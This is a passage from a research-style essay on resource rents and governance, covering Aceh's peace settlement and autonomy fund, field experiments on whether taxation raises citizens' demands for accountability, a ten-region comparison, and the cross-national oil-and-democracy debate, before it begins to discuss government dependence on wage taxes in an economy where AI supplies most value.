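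The revenue share cannot explain the peace by itself. A military offensive from 2003 badly weakened GAM. Then the tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 100,000 people in Aceh and brought in foreign governments and aid agencies, which put pressure on both sides. GAM gave up its demand for independence. In return, Jakarta let it become a political party and compete in local elections, which Aspinall calls a critical concession.

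The two sides signed the Government of Indonesia and Free Aceh Movement's *Memorandum of Understanding* in Helsinki on 15 August 2005. Its main terms were these:

- Aceh keeps 70 percent of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources, now with no end date. Other Indonesian provinces and their districts kept about 15 percent of oil revenue and 30 percent of gas revenue.
- Jakarta pardons everyone who took part in GAM and withdraws the troops and police it had sent in from elsewhere, leaving 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police.
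- GAM disbands its 3,000 fighters and hands over 840 weapons.
- Former fighters, pardoned prisoners and civilians who can show that they suffered losses receive farmland, a job or, if they can't work, social security.

Unlike the Nigerian amnesty, the Aceh agreement covered civilians, and it included a human rights court and a truth commission. Aspinall finds that both sides have tacitly avoided dealing with past abuses, so the people whom soldiers had tortured or widowed gained less than the agreement's text suggests. But the large-scale violence ended, and he considers a return to it almost unimaginable.

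### Who collected the money in Aceh

The agreement put the number of fighters at 3,000, but a later survey that Aspinall cites found 14,300. GAM's leaders would not give Jakarta their fighters' names, so commanders distributed much of the early cash, and many men got small sums or nothing. Released political prisoners did better because the government already had their names and paid them directly, leaving fewer chances for anyone to take a cut. Small Arms Survey (2009) found that these programs did little to keep the peace and sometimes raised tensions. Fighters had stayed close to their villages and often just went home. Peace held because leaders on both sides were committed to it and the public wanted it.

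The commanders went into politics and business. Ansori's *From Insurgency to Bureaucracy* (2013) follows fighters who became officials and contractors, including Muzakir Manaf, GAM's former supreme commander, who went on to lead its party and is now Aceh's governor. The Asia Foundation's *The Contested Corners of Asia* (2013) describes former rebels competing for government contracts, sometimes violently, and ordinary fighters disappointed with leaders who grew rich. It also cites a 2010 survey in which 85 percent of respondents thought corruption was at least as bad as before the peace. Aspinall calls the result a "predatory peace". Abdullah complains in *Who Has Got What?, Why? and How?* that research on these struggles overlooks the rank and file, including women who fought.

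The gas was running out by then, so 70 percent of its revenue was worth less every year. Aceh shipped its last cargo of liquefied gas in 2014. Most of the extra money has come instead from a special autonomy fund, which the national parliament created in the 2006 law that carried out the agreement. According to BPK Aceh's *Temui Mendagri Wali Nanggroe bahas masa depan dana otsus Aceh* (2025), the province receives a sum equal to 2 percent of the national pool of general grants to local governments for the fund's first 15 years, starting in 2008, and 1 percent for the last five. The money is for infrastructure, the local economy, poverty relief, schools, social programs and health. In 2022 the national pool was about 378 trillion rupiah, so Aceh's 2 percent was about 7.6 trillion, or roughly 1.4 million rupiah (95 dollars) per resident.

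In 2010 Governor Irwandi Yusuf, a former GAM strategist, introduced free health insurance for all residents of Aceh, which the fund helped to pay for. In 2018 Indonesia's anticorruption commission arrested him over bribes for projects the fund was paying for, and a court sent him to prison. Lubis, Yusuf and Arysandi (2025), in *Desentralisasi Fiskal Asimetris*, still see a high risk of leakage and corruption.

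Poverty has fallen a good deal since the war, but it fell in the neighboring provinces too. The table shows the share of people below the poverty line, using figures from the national statistics agency.

| | 2005 | March 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 28.7% | 12.3% | 57% |
| North Sumatra | 14.7% | 7.4% | 50% |
| West Sumatra | 10.9% | 5.4% | 51% |
| Indonesia | 16.0% | 8.5% | 47% |

Poverty fell by a slightly larger proportion in Aceh than in its two neighbors, but Aceh is still by far the poorest of the three. Some of Aceh's improvement would have come without the settlement, because war and the tsunami had pushed up its poverty in 2005. But Aceh also lost its gas industry during these years, and its neighbors did not, so the comparison understates the settlement's benefit in that respect. On these figures, the extra money helped the poor modestly at most. But peace itself was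 worth a great deal to people who had lived with extortion on the roads and soldiers in their villages.

### What happens after 2027

Jakarta has kept paying Aceh for more than twenty years after GAM gave up its weapons, which is much better evidence that payment can outlast a threat than anything in the Delta. A law set the percentages and dates of the payments, and Aceh's parties and members of parliament could defend it. The fund's share still fell on schedule to 1 percent in 2023, and the finance ministry took back another 156.7 billion rupiah in 2025, according to VOI's *Aceh Government Hopes Aceh Special Autonomy Funds Are Not Cut Into Pieces*. Lubis and colleagues conclude that Aceh still cannot support itself without the fund, which ends in 2027.

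Recent increases in government transfers to Aceh had little to do with its former rebels. After deadly protests across Indonesia in August 2025, the government raised its planned 2026 transfers to the regions, including Aceh and Papua (The Jakarta Post, *Govt revises 2026 state budget, increases regional spending*, 2025). Severe floods then struck Aceh, and President Prabowo Subianto reversed planned cuts to its transfers so that it could rebuild, ANTARA reported.

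A renewal of Aceh's fund would provide more evidence of why Jakarta pays, now that the gas and the guerrillas are gone. In 2021, Jakarta extended a similar fund for Papua, at the other end of the country, for another twenty years. Papua still has an armed independence movement and a very profitable mine, but it is also much poorer than Aceh, so the extension does not prove that a region must pose a threat to keep its funding.

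In May 2026 parliament's legislation committee backed a bill to revise the 2006 law. One of its members, Muslim Ayub, wants the fund to pay 2.5 percent with no time limit, according to DPR RI's *Muslim Ayub Dana Otsus Aceh Harus Berlanjut Tanpa Batas Waktu* (2026). He says Aceh needs the money because of damage from the floods and the war, and warns that the provincial government would struggle without it. By July the committee's eight proposed changes had grown to 28 articles (RRI's *The Government Discusses the Progress of the Aceh UUPA Revision* (2026)).

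In August the law minister said Prabowo had told him to work with parliament on the revision, and he hoped to finish it within the year. Harian Jogja's *Otsus Aceh Berakhir 2027, Pemerintah Kejar Pembahasan Tahun Ini* (2026) also reports that the security minister had recently urged people in Aceh to protect the peace and respect the national flag, so the war still has some bearing on the discussion.

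On 4 December 2026 the home affairs minister, Tito Karnavian, was still settling the government's position on the bill to amend the law on governing Aceh, according to Liputan6's *Mendagri Pimpin Finalisasi DIM RUU Perubahan UU Pemerintahan Aceh* (2026). Baiquni's *Tito Karnavian Finalisasi DIM RUU Pemerintahan Aceh, Kapasitas Fiskal Jadi Fokus* (2026) reports that one aim is to strengthen Aceh's finances. Parliament had not yet passed the bill, and the last budget year that the old law covers begins on 1 January.

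## Experiments on whether people demand less when the money is not their taxes

Most people in Aceh thought corruption had not fallen since the peace, so they had noticed what was happening to public money that didn't come from their taxes. The taxation effect predicts that they would do less about it than taxpayers would. Case studies can't test this well, because people in an oil town may stay quiet for many reasons, including fear and contentment. An experiment can test it well if it randomly assigns which people think of public money as their taxes.

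Writers often merge the prediction that people demand less when the money is not their taxes with the prediction that governments can safely ignore people they do not tax, but either could be true without the other. Untaxed people may complain loudly and get nothing, and a government that wants taxpayers' earnings to grow may give them good schools even if they stay silent. The experiments since 2010 study what people ask for and provide much less evidence about how governments respond.

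### Telling people where the money comes from

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) reports an experiment with 1,863 adults in 93 villages of Blora, a poor farming district on Java that has oil and gas. In the three months before the 2010 election for district head, canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. People in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40), and the canvasser took back 4,000 as a pretend tax. The canvasser put that money on a board that represented the district budget and added 6,000 from other sources. People in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah and kept it all. The canvasser put a separate 10,000 on their board, with 8,000 of it standing for transfers from Jakarta, oil and gas money and other windfalls. Everyone ended up with 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of the same size. Afterward, the tax group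 believed on average that local taxpayers supplied 38 percent of the real budget, and the windfall group believed 10 percent.

Canvassers then showed half of each group how the district had spent its 2008 budget and told the other half unrelated facts about Blora. People had expected about 55 percent of the budget to go to services and programs for citizens, but the true figure was 30 percent. Finally, everyone received a postcard they could use to tell the district government to do better or to say they were satisfied. They had a day to drop it in a mailbox, which was ten minutes' walk away on average.

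| Percent of participants | Windfall group, no spending figures | Tax group, no spending figures | Windfall group, spending figures | Tax group, spending figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in learning more about the budget | 73 | 77 | 79 | 85 |
| Returned the postcard | 77 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Asked for better government, minus those who said they were satisfied | 71 | 77 | 78 | 75 |

Overall, the tax group was 5 percentage points more interested in the budget. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000, so it is probably real, even though this was the only one of Paler's eight main measures on which the groups clearly differed on average. But people could show interest just by saying yes to a canvasser. Returning the postcard took more effort, and the tax group was no more likely to do it. The tax group's postcards were more critical only among people who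 had not seen the spending figures.

The journal version is *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). In 2022 Loomas and colleagues re-ran its analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of its eight claims. This checked the calculations but did not test whether the same experiment would give the same results elsewhere.

De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, tested a related idea in Ghana and Uganda with large, nationally representative samples. They varied whether public money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then gave people a chance to sign petitions and donate money to have the spending scrutinized. According to *Taxation without representation* (2017), an earlier version of the study, about half the participants did so, regardless of where the money came from. The source also made no difference to how much theft people expected or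 how many public services they thought the money would buy. The same was true among people who paid taxes themselves and among richer and better-educated people.

These results conflict with Paler's less than they seem to. Signing a petition or giving money is more like returning a postcard than telling a canvasser that the budget sounds interesting, and Paler's tax group did not return more postcards either. In all three countries, telling people that public money came from taxes did little to make them act.

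### A tax collector at the door

The experiment in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, involved a real tax. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and the province governed from Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. The governor turned to the property tax, which hardly any resident had ever paid, much as Colombian towns began taxing more after they lost their royalties.

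For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Weigel worked with the provincial government, which randomly chose 253 of the city's 431 neighborhoods for tax collectors to visit first. Between April and December 2016, the collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked most owners for about two dollars, roughly a day's income for a typical household. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

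The country's elections were on hold, so Weigel needed other ways to measure demands. In early 2017 the government held five public meetings about taxes and spending and invited people from both kinds of neighborhood. Weigel's team also handed out forms for rating the provincial government anonymously, to be dropped in a locked box downtown. In neighborhoods without collectors, 16 percent of those surveyed went to a meeting or handed in a form. Where collectors had been, the figure was 5 percentage points higher, a 31 percent increase, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Those who took part gave up about a day's household income on average, counting the motorcycle taxi and their time. The collectors had visited eight months earlier on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

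This is the strongest evidence that taxation itself makes people demand more. People in untaxed neighborhoods who had received a flier announcing the campaign took part as often as their neighbors, so the taxed neighborhoods probably didn't look more active just because untaxed residents had expected a collector, never seen one, and given up on the government. People who lived near the edge of an untaxed neighborhood took part no more than those farther away, so resentment at being taxed first doesn't explain the result either.

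The study has limits. Fighting forced Weigel to drop 71 neighborhoods and the government to cancel later meetings, though the dropped neighborhoods were evenly spread between the two groups. Taxed residents also reported less contact with their neighborhood chiefs, so some of the new activity may have replaced going to the chiefs. In a brief on the study, the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) asks whether the effect would wear off once collectors' visits became routine, and points to a study of property tax reform in Sierra Leone that addresses the question.

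Untaxed people in Kananga asked for less, but they were still about three quarters as likely to take part as taxed people. Forty-two percent of those surveyed were unemployed. A government can evidently tax people, and prompt them to demand more, even when many of them are unemployed, though a household with no income at all could not have paid even two dollars.

### Why the results differ

A tax might work by making people feel that public money is theirs. Paler's tax group was 4 points more likely to think the budget belonged to citizens rather than to the district government, and 5 points more likely to think it mattered to their daily lives. But 77 percent of the windfall group also thought the money belonged to citizens, so a tax had little room to change that view. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, the published version of the study in Ghana and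 Uganda, gives the same explanation for its result, that people there already feel strong ownership over all public money. *Owning It* reports further experiments in the two countries, in which stronger feelings of ownership led people to demand more of their governments. If that is right, a tax is only one way to create the feeling, and Alaska's dividend, which pays residents, may be another.

Loss aversion is another possible reason. People generally mind losing ten dollars more than they mind missing out on ten dollars, so stolen tax money should anger them more than stolen oil money that they never held. The evidence for this is weak. Paler asked people to choose between a certain sum and a gamble for 4,000 rupiah. People who felt the tax as a loss should have been more willing to gamble to win the money back, but the taxed and untaxed groups chose alike. In Kananga, households that had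 paid were no more likely to take part than registered households that had not. But that comparison is imprecise and can't rule out that paying raised participation by as much as 6 points, which is more than the estimated effect of the whole campaign. Weigel responds that people who pay tend to be richer and friendlier to the government, so the comparison should overstate the effect of paying.

Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining, because residents can withhold taxes until they get something in return. Most of the comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more say in government in exchange for future taxes. One person complained about erosion that the government had done nothing to stop and asked, "so why should we pay?" The collectors' visits may also have shown people that the government had become worth lobbying. Taxed residents thought it knew more about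 them, collected more money and lost less of it to theft. But people who lived next to taxed neighborhoods, and had a good chance of seeing collectors at work, were no more active than other untaxed residents. Weigel allows that both explanations may be partly right.

Bargaining would also explain why the experiment in Ghana and Uganda found no effect. Participants there heard about taxes but had no payment to refuse. Much of what ordinary people pay in such countries is value-added tax, which shops include in their prices. Shoppers hardly notice it and can't withhold it without giving up necessities such as food. In Blora, participants could see the pretend tax, but the canvasser took it without giving them a choice. People could refuse to pay only in Kananga, where most of them did.

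Paler and de la Cuesta's team compared tax money with windfalls, while Weigel compared people the government tried to tax with people it had not yet tried to tax. Weigel's experiment in Kananga therefore shows that a real tax can increase people's demands, but not that oil money would have reduced those demands.

### What people know about the money

Paler expected the spending figures to anger the tax group more, because that group had been led to see the wasted money as its own, but they angered both groups about equally. The share of people dissatisfied with how the district managed its budget rose from 51 to 86 percent in the windfall group and from 53 to 86 percent in the tax group. Interest in learning more rose by 7 points in the windfall group and 8 in the tax group. People who believed that nearly all the money came from Jakarta or from oil cared just as much when they learned how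 little of it reached them.

Some of the reluctance to make demands on government that theorists blame on low taxes may instead come from people not knowing how much money their government has. In Campos, a Brazilian oil town, most residents underestimated the royalties, and they would at least have learned from a tax bill that the town had money. But a government or a charity can give people that information without taxing anyone.

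*Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 206 communities in Cabo Delgado, the northern province of Mozambique where companies had found one of the world's largest gas fields. In the spring of 2017, a campaign explained how big the discovery was, what the government might earn and what rights local people had to a share. The campaign informed only the local chief in 50 randomly chosen communities, and reached everyone in 101 through meetings, plays and pamphlets. It did not run in the other 55.

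The researchers gave chiefs money to buy food for community meetings and checked how much they spent on it. Chiefs kept 23 percent on average without the campaign, and 14 percentage points more where only the chief had heard about the gas. Residents of these communities also put more effort into winning favors from leaders, though they knew no more about the gas than before. Chiefs kept about as much where everyone had heard about the gas as they did without the campaign. Informing residents therefore seems to have prevented the additional theft, but not to have reduced theft below its usual level.

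The full campaign made residents more active in their communities by 0.14 standard deviations and raised their demands for accountability by only 0.06. Its effect on violence looks larger. An Islamist insurgency began in the province that October, and 13 percent of the communities without a campaign later had a violent event within five kilometers. The share was 9 percentage points lower where everyone had been informed. But 13 percent of 55 communities is only about seven, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Armand and colleagues think residents who expected to benefit from the gas had more to lose by joining the fighting.

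The government had not yet received most of the money, and the experiment did not vary anyone's taxes. The experiment shows that information can make people more demanding about a windfall, which fits Paler's result, but it doesn't show whether a tax would have made them even more demanding.

### Whether governments have to respond

In the school example, a petition adds to *p* only if the people who sign it can also hurt the government, such as by voting an official out, blocking a road or refusing to pay. Residents of Kananga could make only a weak threat to withhold their property tax, because it brought in just under 5 percent of the province's revenue. The province kept collecting the tax door to door in later years. Weigel's evidence covers what residents did and believed, not whether the government repaired any roads.

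The other experiments have the same gap. Paler's partners planned to pass the postcard results to the candidates for district head, but she did not track what the winner did. She ends by calling for research on whether taxes change politicians' behavior. De la Cuesta and colleagues came closer with a similar experiment on more than 500 members of parliament, but it covered their beliefs about the different kinds of revenue, not how they spent it. Armand and colleagues did observe leaders handling money, but because nobody's taxes differed, their study can't show whether a chief finds it easier to ignore people who pay no taxes.

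The equal demands in Ghana and Uganda are therefore only partly reassuring. A government funded by oil may receive as many complaints as one funded by taxes but lose much less by ignoring them. If so, people in rentier regions are not too passive, and teaching them to ask for more would not be enough.

Martínez's study of Colombian towns remains better evidence on how governments respond, because he measured services and not just demands. But the mayors may have improved services for reasons other than pressure from residents, such as wanting people to keep paying taxes.

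## What the regions have in common and where they differ

Officials in Formosa, Chechnya and Alaska all spend money that their residents did not earn. Formosa's residents get secure public jobs, and Alaskans get a yearly check. Chechens get pensions from Moscow but live under a police force that nobody there can restrain. The table compares ten places on the factors most likely to explain these differences.

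| Region | Rent, and who controls it | Local labor wanted? | Did votes count? | Could people disrupt production or leave? | National backstop | What residents received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa | Federal transfers; governor | Little, outside government | Yes, on unequal terms | Little to disrupt; free to move | Weak against one-party rule | Public jobs; many unmet basic needs |
| Neuquén | Royalties and transfers; governor, with a share for mayors | Yes, in booms | Yes | Frequent strikes; free to move | Federal transfers | Public works and jobs, but too few services for newcomers |
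| Colombian oil towns before 2012 | Royalties; mayor, with armed groups taking some | Little | Yes, under armed pressure | Armed groups could attack pipelines | Agency that removed mayors | Little gain in services; more paramilitary attacks |
| Brazilian coastal towns | Offshore royalties; mayor | Not for oil | Yes | Rigs out of reach; free to move | Federal audits and police | Public jobs, few better services; cash in Maricá |
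| Louisiana, 1928–36 | Tax on oil and gas extraction; governor's machine | Yes, in refining | For white adults, mostly | Free to move | Federal courts and prosecutors | Schoolbooks, patronage, unequal schools |
| Alaska | Oil revenue and fund earnings; legislature and governor | Some, much of it flown in | Yes | Free to leave, at little cost to the state | Federal courts and prosecutors | Yearly cash; struggling schools |
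| Yamal and Khanty-Mansi | Taxes on oil and gas companies; Moscow takes most | Yes, much of it flown in | Hardly | Workers could leave; herders had no veto | National pensions | High wages and spending; neglect of herders |
| Chechnya | Federal transfers; Ramzan Kadyrov | Mainly for security forces | No | Police seized a critic's mother who had left | Pensions, but no restraint on Kadyrov | Pensions and services; torture |
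| Niger Delta | Share of national oil revenue; state governors | Little | Not under military rule; imperfectly since 1999 | Yes, by attacking pipelines | Troops; a suspended governor | Stipends for fighters; pollution and poor services |
| Aceh | Gas revenue, later a special fund; Jakarta, then the province | Little | Little under Suharto; yes since 2005 | Fighting closed gas fields | Troops, then payments set by law | Wartime abuse; later cash for fighters and health insurance |

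Ten places are too few to separate this many possible explanations, and almost every pattern among them has an exception.

### Patterns and exceptions

Residents whose votes counted were mostly safe from organized violence. State forces committed the worst abuses in Chechnya, in Aceh and among the Ogoni, where people had no realistic way to vote out those responsible. Colombia is the exception. Its oil towns elected their mayors, but paramilitary attacks still rose with the oil price. Armed groups there may have influenced the elections. According to *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power and How?*, higher oil prices in Colombia reduced electoral competition and helped legislators sympathetic to the paramilitaries win seats.

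Votes did much less to secure good services. Brazilian voters re-elected mayors who had achieved little with their royalties, while Yamal's government spends generously on residents whose votes hardly matter. It can easily afford to, because the district has half a million people and most of Russia's gas.

Governments and companies usually offered more where they wanted workers or soldiers. Soviet planners built whole towns to settle people in Khanty-Mansi, and Russian governors raised enlistment bonuses when they fell behind on recruiting. Alaska is the clearest exception because it pays the same dividend to a child, a pensioner and an oil engineer. The benefits of being needed also tend not to reach other people in the region. Yamal's gas industry paid its crews well in the same years that the authorities stopped vaccinating the herders' reindeer.

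The power to stop production brought money mainly to people who could do damage. In the Niger Delta, the amnesty paid fighters but not fishermen. The unarmed Ogoni kept their wells closed for three decades and received no such deal. Aceh is an exception, since its settlement covered civilians and the province later gave every resident health insurance. But the settlement came after the tsunami and a military offensive, so the threat to the gas fields can't be the only cause.

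National institutions caught individual wrongdoers more often than they changed how a region was run. A Colombian agency removed mayors without improving services in the oil towns, and Argentina's Supreme Court blocked two governors without ending family rule in the provinces. The main exception is Colombia's royalty reform, which changed the system and was followed by lower poverty. Residents can rely on national institutions only when the people running them have no stake in the abuse, and in Chechnya and in Nigeria's Rivers State, the national government contributed to it.

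### Sharing, stealing and holding on to power

Governments shared some of their rents with residents, wasted or stole some, and used some to stay in power. A government can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, so the single label "curse" hides important differences. Huey Long's Louisiana gave every schoolchild free books while his allies took control of the officials who ran elections. Neuquén is one of the Argentine oil provinces that prudently put most of their extra royalties toward debt, yet one party governed it for six decades.

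A single payment can also both share wealth and buy support. A provincial salary in Formosa supports a family and gives it a reason not to oppose the governor. One way to tell sharing from buying support is to check whether known opponents of the government receive the same benefits as everyone else. Alaska's dividend passes that test, but provincial jobs in Formosa probably don't.

Whether politicians can use resource revenue to win votes seems to depend on who can stop them. Bhavnani and colleagues compared about 950 Brazilian towns to study how oil royalties helped mayors win re-election. In towns with weak institutions, mayors with more oil money hired more people and spent more on administration and on their own campaigns, and turnout rose. The researchers expected no such effect where councils, courts and auditors could check the mayor.

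Theft is harder to measure. Ross cites a study by Andersen and coauthors that tracked foreign deposits in tax havens instead of relying on opinions about corruption. When oil and gas income rose, these deposits rose in autocracies but not in democracies. Elections are not a sure protection, though, since voters had elected the two Nigerian governors who were later convicted of crimes involving public money. Ross also cites Asher and Novosad's finding that in India's mining areas, higher mineral prices helped more candidates with criminal records win. Rents may therefore affect who seeks office as well as how officials behave.

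Sharing rents through public jobs can itself do harm. In *Is There Evidence for a Subnational Resource Curse?*, Cust and Viale (2016) describe a risk they call "Peruvian disease". When a local government with a lot of new money hires people and buys goods, it pushes up local wages and prices. Farms and factories that sell outside the region can't raise their prices to match, so they shrink. If this happened in Formosa, it would help explain why so few people there earn a living independently of the governor. Cust and Viale say the research points to this risk, but they don't claim to have measured it.

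### Limits of comparing regions

Most regional research does not show that resources leave regions poorer. Cust and Viale found limited evidence of a net economic loss in producing regions, and Manzano and Gutiérrez (2019), in *The Subnational Resource Curse*, call the literature on the curse's features and causes "not conclusive". *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a history of the idea, reports that recent studies that better isolate cause and effect have challenged the view that extraction is a curse. These findings mainly concern income and growth, though, and a region can become richer while its government treats people badly.

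Regional averages can also hide who gained. Cust and Viale point out that few case studies separate the people who already lived near a mine from those who moved there for work. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents who earn 100 each, and 200 engineers arrive who earn 250. Average income rises to 125, although no original resident earns more. The average can also rise because the poorest residents leave. The harm is easier to locate because the pollution stays near the well, while profits and taxes mostly go to shareholders and the national treasury.

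A comparison within one country also misses any harm that rents do to the whole country. If oil money made Nigeria's national government worse at running schools everywhere, schools in the Delta and the north would both suffer, and comparing them would not reveal it. Regional studies are good at measuring the extra effect of living where the money arrives, but they provide little evidence about what a national government would do if it depended on rents.

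National governments limit some of the harm that regional governments do to residents. A retired Chechen gets a pension under national rules, American courts protected newcomers to Alaska, and a young person in Formosa can move to Buenos Aires without a visa. But belonging to a larger country hurt the Niger Delta and Aceh, because their national governments took most of the oil and gas money and sent in soldiers. An independent Delta would have had more money, though not necessarily better governors.

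Several of these regions depend on transfers rather than resources. Unlike the location of oil, transfers are a political choice, and politicians may send more to places that are poor or dangerous. Chechnya's misrule could therefore partly explain its transfers, instead of the other way around. The evidence from Brazil avoids this problem because population thresholds set the amounts, but the evidence from Argentina avoids it only partly. Governors may also spend transfers differently from oil money, as they did in Argentina's oil provinces.

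Taxes on other people's work pay for these transfers. Formosa's government can manage without taxing its residents because Argentina taxes workers and shoppers elsewhere, and Moscow pays for Chechnya in much the same way. These regional governments do not need their own residents' labor, but their countries still need labor in general, so a national government that neglected schools everywhere would eventually lose revenue.

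Most adults in these regions who wanted work could still find some. Even governments that did not need their residents for revenue governed people who had wages, workplaces, unions and savings. Residents of Brazil's coastal towns kept the jobs they already had, and in Formosa the government was the main employer. The closest case to a collapse in the value of labor is Colombia's coffee slump, when farm wages fell by about a third and violence rose. Even then, people could still pick coffee for lower pay, and coffee prices later recovered. None of the ten cases shows how a government treats a population that has had no paid work for a generation.

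Researchers and journalists tend to write about the extremes. Formosa stands out even among Argentina's poorer provinces, Chechnya is exceptional in Russia, and no other American state resembles Alaska. Less dramatic cases must be common, since the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Close to Home* reports that about 30 of 58 countries assessed in 2013 shared some resource revenue with lower levels of government. This is less of a problem for the statistical studies of Brazil and Colombia, which cover hundreds of towns, many of them unremarkable. But in both countries a few towns received most of the royalties, so even those averages depend heavily on unusual places.

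### The dispute over whole countries

Independent states have no national government to fall back on, so they should show more clearly how governments behave when they live on rents. But political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Ross argues that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the oil nationalizations of the 1970s. He notes that between 1960 and his 2015 review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region and type of institution.

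Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected the claim in 2011, finding that increases in oil income did not make countries less democratic. Something else, such as a long history of weak government, might make a country both autocratic and dependent on oil, so they followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and compared each with its own past.

Ross replies that bad politics discourages oil companies from exploring, so autocracies should look poorer in oil than they are, which would hide a resource curse rather than create the appearance of one. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as developing countries do. He also cites his own work with Jørgen Andersen, which reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, allowed the effect of oil to differ after 1980, and found the harmful effect. The nationalizations gave Andersen and Ross an independent reason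 to choose that cutoff, which weakens the objection that researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the data can often find an effect.

*The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017) examines a different problem, missing data. Researchers usually drop any country and year with a missing figure, and dictatorships publish less than democracies. In the studies Lall examined, this removed about 42 percent of cases on average and left too many democracies in the samples. He estimated the missing figures from the rest of the data, repeating this several times to allow for uncertainty, and reran seven studies. The results largely converged, showing a curse only since the 1970s. The estimates for secretive governments are still informed guesses, but dropping those governments is probably worse.

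Skeptics of the resource curse also have strong evidence. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse occurs overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf monarchies distort the results through survivorship bias, the error of drawing general lessons from the cases that happened to last. When they correct for this, the evidence for a curse disappears. After the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America became democracies, while those in Southeast Asia split between democracy and dictatorship. Smith and Waldner also suggest that oil helped some new democracies survive.

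Some of the disagreement may come from measuring oil sales instead of profit. Suppose two countries each sell a million barrels at 70 dollars, but a barrel costs 10 dollars to produce in one and 60 in the other. Most studies would count them as equally rich in oil, although the first makes 60 million dollars in profit and the second only 10 million. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz, 2022) used data on more than 3,800 large oilfields to estimate how hard the oil was to extract. Only easily extracted oil was associated with worse political outcomes, and the most difficult oil may have been associated with slightly more democracy. These results fit the theory about rents better than they fit a general claim about oil. They may also explain why transfers, which cost a regional government nothing to produce, can be as politically useful to governors as a productive oilfield.

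The effect of resource wealth also seems to depend on how democratic or secure a government already is. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, studied changes in the world price of each country's main export. A windfall had no effect on democracies and almost none on firmly established autocracies, but it made less secure autocracies harsher. They give the example of Kazakhstan, where a 2002 law cut the number of legal parties from nineteen to eight after the oil price had doubled over three years. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar ones and finds that oil usually reduced democracy in the long run, except in countries that were already highly democratic.

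Regional studies support the view that institutions matter, but they also reveal harm that national scores miss. Argentina counts as a democracy, and its national score hardly reflects what it is like to oppose the governor in Formosa. Bhavnani and colleagues suggest that research on why Latin American oil states became democratic may overlook such differences within them. None of the ten places in the table is in the Middle East, yet rents kept politicians in office longer in several of them. This is evidence against the idea that rents cause political trouble only around the Persian Gulf, but it does not refute Smith and Waldner, who ask whether whole countries become or remain autocracies.

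Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that there is still no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. The evidence that oil turns settled democracies into dictatorships is much weaker.

A recent test case is Guyana, a small South American democracy where ExxonMobil found enormous offshore oilfields in 2015. The government delayed a constitutionally required election, then refused for five months to accept that it had lost the 2020 vote. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), which draws partly on 11 interviews, traces the crisis to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country whose parties had disputed elections for decades, rather than to oil. Oil already supplied more than 37 percent of government revenue when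 the paper was written, but commercial production had begun only in 2019, so long-run harm could still appear. The same caution about blaming oil applies to regions such as Louisiana, where one-party rule was older than the oil money.

If rents help autocrats, losing those rents should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Fifteen years later, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher than the trend among oil producers would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests and electoral competition grew. Before its peak, the post-1980 group had been falling steadily further behind countries without oil in democracy, and afterward the gap only stopped widening.

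Falling rents can also bring instability. Vlaskamp (2025), in *Pathways to instability*, studied 29 oil-rich countries after oil prices fell in the 1980s. Countries that depended heavily on oil but had little of it per person became unstable, but only if they also had extensive patronage, relatively generous public services or considerable political freedom. With so few countries, these three routes to instability may fit past cases better than they would predict new ones. Still, the result suggests that people who have come to rely on government jobs or services can make trouble when the government takes those away. Alaskans did so in 2019 after the governor cut the university's funding, and he had to restore much of it.

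## What this predicts where AI supplies most economic value

Unlike the governments of Formosa and Chechnya, a national government has no larger country to support it. It can stop needing its people's work only if taxes on AI replace the taxes it now collects on that work.

### How much governments depend on wages

According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which covers 38 mostly rich countries, personal income tax supplied 40.0 percent of US tax revenue in 2023 and social security contributions 23.5 percent. Consumption taxes supplied 16.6 percent and taxes on company profits 8.6 percent. The average OECD country got 23.7 percent from personal income tax, 25.5 percent from social security contributions, 31.3 percent from consumption taxes and 11.9 percent from company profits.

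Social security contributions come almost entirely out of wages, but income tax also falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. The OECD (2025) broke down income tax by source in 29 countries and found that wages were the largest source in every one. They accounted for 60 to 80 percent of income tax in 15 countries, more than 80 percent in nine and less than 60 percent in five.

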